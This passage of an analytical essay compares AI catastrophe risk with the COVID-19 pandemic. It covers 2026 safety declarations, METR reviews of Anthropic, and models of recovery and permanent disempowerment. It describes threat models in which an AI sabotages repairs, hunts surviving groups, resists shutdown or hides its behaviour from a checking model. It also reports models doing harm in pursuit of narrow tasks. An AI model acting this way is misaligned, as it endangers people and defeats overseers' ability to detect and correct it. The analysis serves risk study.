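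In November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a separate declaration. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) commits them to establishing a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak. The United States took part in the talks but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

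The White House accord came two months after Anthropic's first disclosure on 30 July, and most governments took about as long to act on COVID-19. The reaction to AI came earlier relative to the harm, since nobody had died, but it was much weaker. Two months into the pandemic response, many governments had closed schools and ordered people to stay at home, while the accord and the Paris Call set no binding limit on what companies may build.

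People made some practical changes. Britain's AI Security Institute stopped giving models internet access by default in its security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its incidents on poor operational security and on its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also described changes it had already made. The United States and China took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and in November Amodei proposed laws that would require other companies to have them too and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

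The first results of outside access were mixed. METR, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The company may have been right about that, but the removal means other experts can't check METR's reasoning the way they could check estimates of excess deaths.

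METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger from AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it.

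### Recovering from a threat that can plan

After a pandemic, repair gets easier as people become immune and cases fall. But a capable AI system might keep interfering with repairs, for example by sending false instructions to repair crews or attacking equipment that engineers had just restored.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose engineers repair a share r of all broken systems each week, while attacks disable a share a of all working ones. The share of systems that work will settle at

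r / (r + a)

If engineers repair 10% of broken systems each week and nobody attacks, every system eventually works again. If attacks also disable 2% of working systems each week, the share that work settles at 83%. If attacks disable 10%, it settles at 50%. COVID-19 made workers ill but didn't attack power stations or payment systems, so the attack rate was zero. The speed of recovery from the pandemic is therefore evidence only about the repair rate.

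An adversary could also make the fates of surviving groups depend on one another. In the earlier example of 800 separate groups, humanity almost certainly survived because no group's fate affected another's. An AI system that searched for survivors would be a shared threat to every group, and that threat might not end, as a drought would. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of finding and destroying each remaining group in any year, and nothing else threatens them. After a century, an average of about five groups would remain, and the chance that all 800 had been destroyed would be 0.9%. After two centuries, that chance would be 97%. A group that survives the first year of a pandemic has probably survived the worst, but this danger would last as long as the system kept running.

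People would try to switch off a dangerous AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests this might be difficult because the system could run in many places at once, people might depend on it for essential services, and they might not detect the danger in time. These reasons don't show that shutdown would fail, and nobody has seen an AI system prevent a worldwide recovery. But they do mean that the recovery probability Q could be much lower for an AI catastrophe than for a pandemic that killed the same number of people.

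### Permanent loss without a catastrophe

The earlier identity for permanent loss covered only losses that come through a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds the missing part. Let C be a global catastrophe caused by AI and E an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The first term is the earlier identity, and the second is the chance that humanity suffers a permanent loss without such a catastrophe. The formula follows from the rules of probability and holds for any values, so it doesn't show that either term is large.

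In the second case, people might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems make them faster, cheaper or better. Companies that kept humans in charge might lose business, and governments might rely on advice that no official could check. Handing over decisions is not itself a catastrophe, since people may still be able to reverse it. The loss of control would be permanent only if people could no longer replace the systems, overrule them or rebuild the institutions that once governed society.

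For a natural pandemic, the second term is close to zero, because a disease cannot take control of society without first making many people ill. For AI, the second term could be larger than the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P(C) is 10%, Q is 0.9 and the second term is 3%. The total risk is then 0.10 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.03, or 4%. If better food stores and emergency plans raised Q to 0.99, the first term would fall from 1% to 0.1%, but the total would still be 3.1%, and it would be 3% even if recovery from every catastrophe were certain.

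The usual signs of recovery would also be misleading, because world output and life expectancy could be at record levels while people lost control of their future. There would be no obvious moment to react either. In 2020 people could see from the full hospitals that something was wrong, but a gradual loss of influence might look like a series of useful new products.

A fall in Q does not prove that the world has become more dangerous. Suppose AI has an 8% chance of causing a mild catastrophe, from which humanity recovers 99% of the time, and a 2% chance of causing a severe one, from which it recovers half the time. Q is then about 0.89, and the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe is 1.08%. If new safeguards prevented every mild catastrophe, Q would fall to 0.5 because only severe ones would remain, but the risk of permanent loss would also fall, to 1%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*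 therefore recommends comparing the whole first term instead of Q alone.

### Reasons the danger may be smaller

The contrast between a passive virus and a scheming AI system is partly overdrawn, because SARS-CoV-2 also adapted. Natural selection produced the Alpha, Delta and Omicron variants, which spread faster or partly escaped immunity, and people still prevented many deaths. But natural selection favors random mutations that help a virus spread now, while a scheming AI system could prepare for defenses that do not yet exist or appear harmless until people relaxed their precautions.

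AI also depends on people, who still run the industries that supply data centres with electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips. An AI system that destroyed civilization would probably soon destroy itself, so a two-century hunt for survivors is hard to imagine unless machines could already maintain the whole supply chain. This dependence is a good reason to lower the first term of the formula, at least for now. It is a much weaker reason to lower the second, because a system that needed human workers could gain control while keeping them alive and employed.

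Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. They could find weaknesses in software before attackers do, and might help engineers repair damage. How much this helps depends on who gets the tools first and on whether the defending systems have the same faults as the attacking ones. If many institutions relied on the same model, one flaw could disable many defences at once.

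The incidents of 2026 give some reason to hope that early failures will be small and correctable. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. One of its own models then examined more closely the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out, and the search found nothing else as serious. Developers could then study the known failures and change how they trained and tested their models. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

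This hope depends on finding failures while they are small. Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts, and a more capable system might hide its behaviour from the model that checks the records. Trial and error can work very well until the first error that people cannot survive, and we cannot tell how near that error is from a long series of small, corrected failures.

### Reference classes for AI

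Nobody has observed an AI system more capable than humans at everything, so there is no base rate for what happens when one arrives. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tries to find a starting point by comparing superhuman AI with several kinds of past events. Its estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines these comparisons.

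| Reference class | Question asked | Weighted average over 50 years | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | How likely is the threat to end humanity? | 0.005% | 0.056% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | How likely is one to kill everyone? | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | How likely is one to end humanity? | 3.9% | 6.3% |
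| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | What share of other species dies out? | 6.7% | 67% |

The averages in the first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 1,000. A pandemic fits best in the first row, so people who treat AI as one more danger like COVID-19 have chosen the class with the lowest numbers, perhaps without noticing. They may be right, but they need to explain why AI is more like an asteroid or a disease than like the arrival of humans among other animals. People who start with the last row should explain why a product that people design, sell and can switch off is like a rival species.

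The figure for inventions depends heavily on which ones count as threatening. No invention has ended humanity, so Freitas-Groff has to combine that record with a prior assumption about the risk. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the method gives an estimate of 0.5/(n + 1), which is 4.5% for 10 inventions and 0.6% for 80. Survivorship bias affects the record of inventions as well.

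The same exercise gives much higher figures for AI control of resources than for extinction. Depending on the method, AI would take over 5% to 60% of the resources people now control, with averages of about 16% to 26%. Some of that control could benefit people, so these are not estimates of disaster. Freitas-Groff thinks the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, lies between the figures for extinction and control. This fits the idea that the second term of the formula could exceed the first.

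Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and wants people to adjust the numbers in light of other arguments. Amodei goes further and argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Reference classes are still useful for checking whether a very high or very low estimate relies on a single comparison, but they can't show how much a particular safeguard would help.

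Evidence about present AI systems suggests a low risk for now. In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and drew only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

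METR's reason matters more than its verdict because it affects what can be inferred from AI's safety record. The mildness of SARS-CoV-2 limited the pandemic's harm, so the low share of humanity killed was weak evidence that people could cope with a much deadlier virus. If AI has caused no catastrophe mainly because current models are too weak, its safety record is equally weak evidence about stronger ones. Companies are also spending enormous sums to make AI more capable, whereas nobody was trying to make the virus more capable, although it became more contagious as it evolved.
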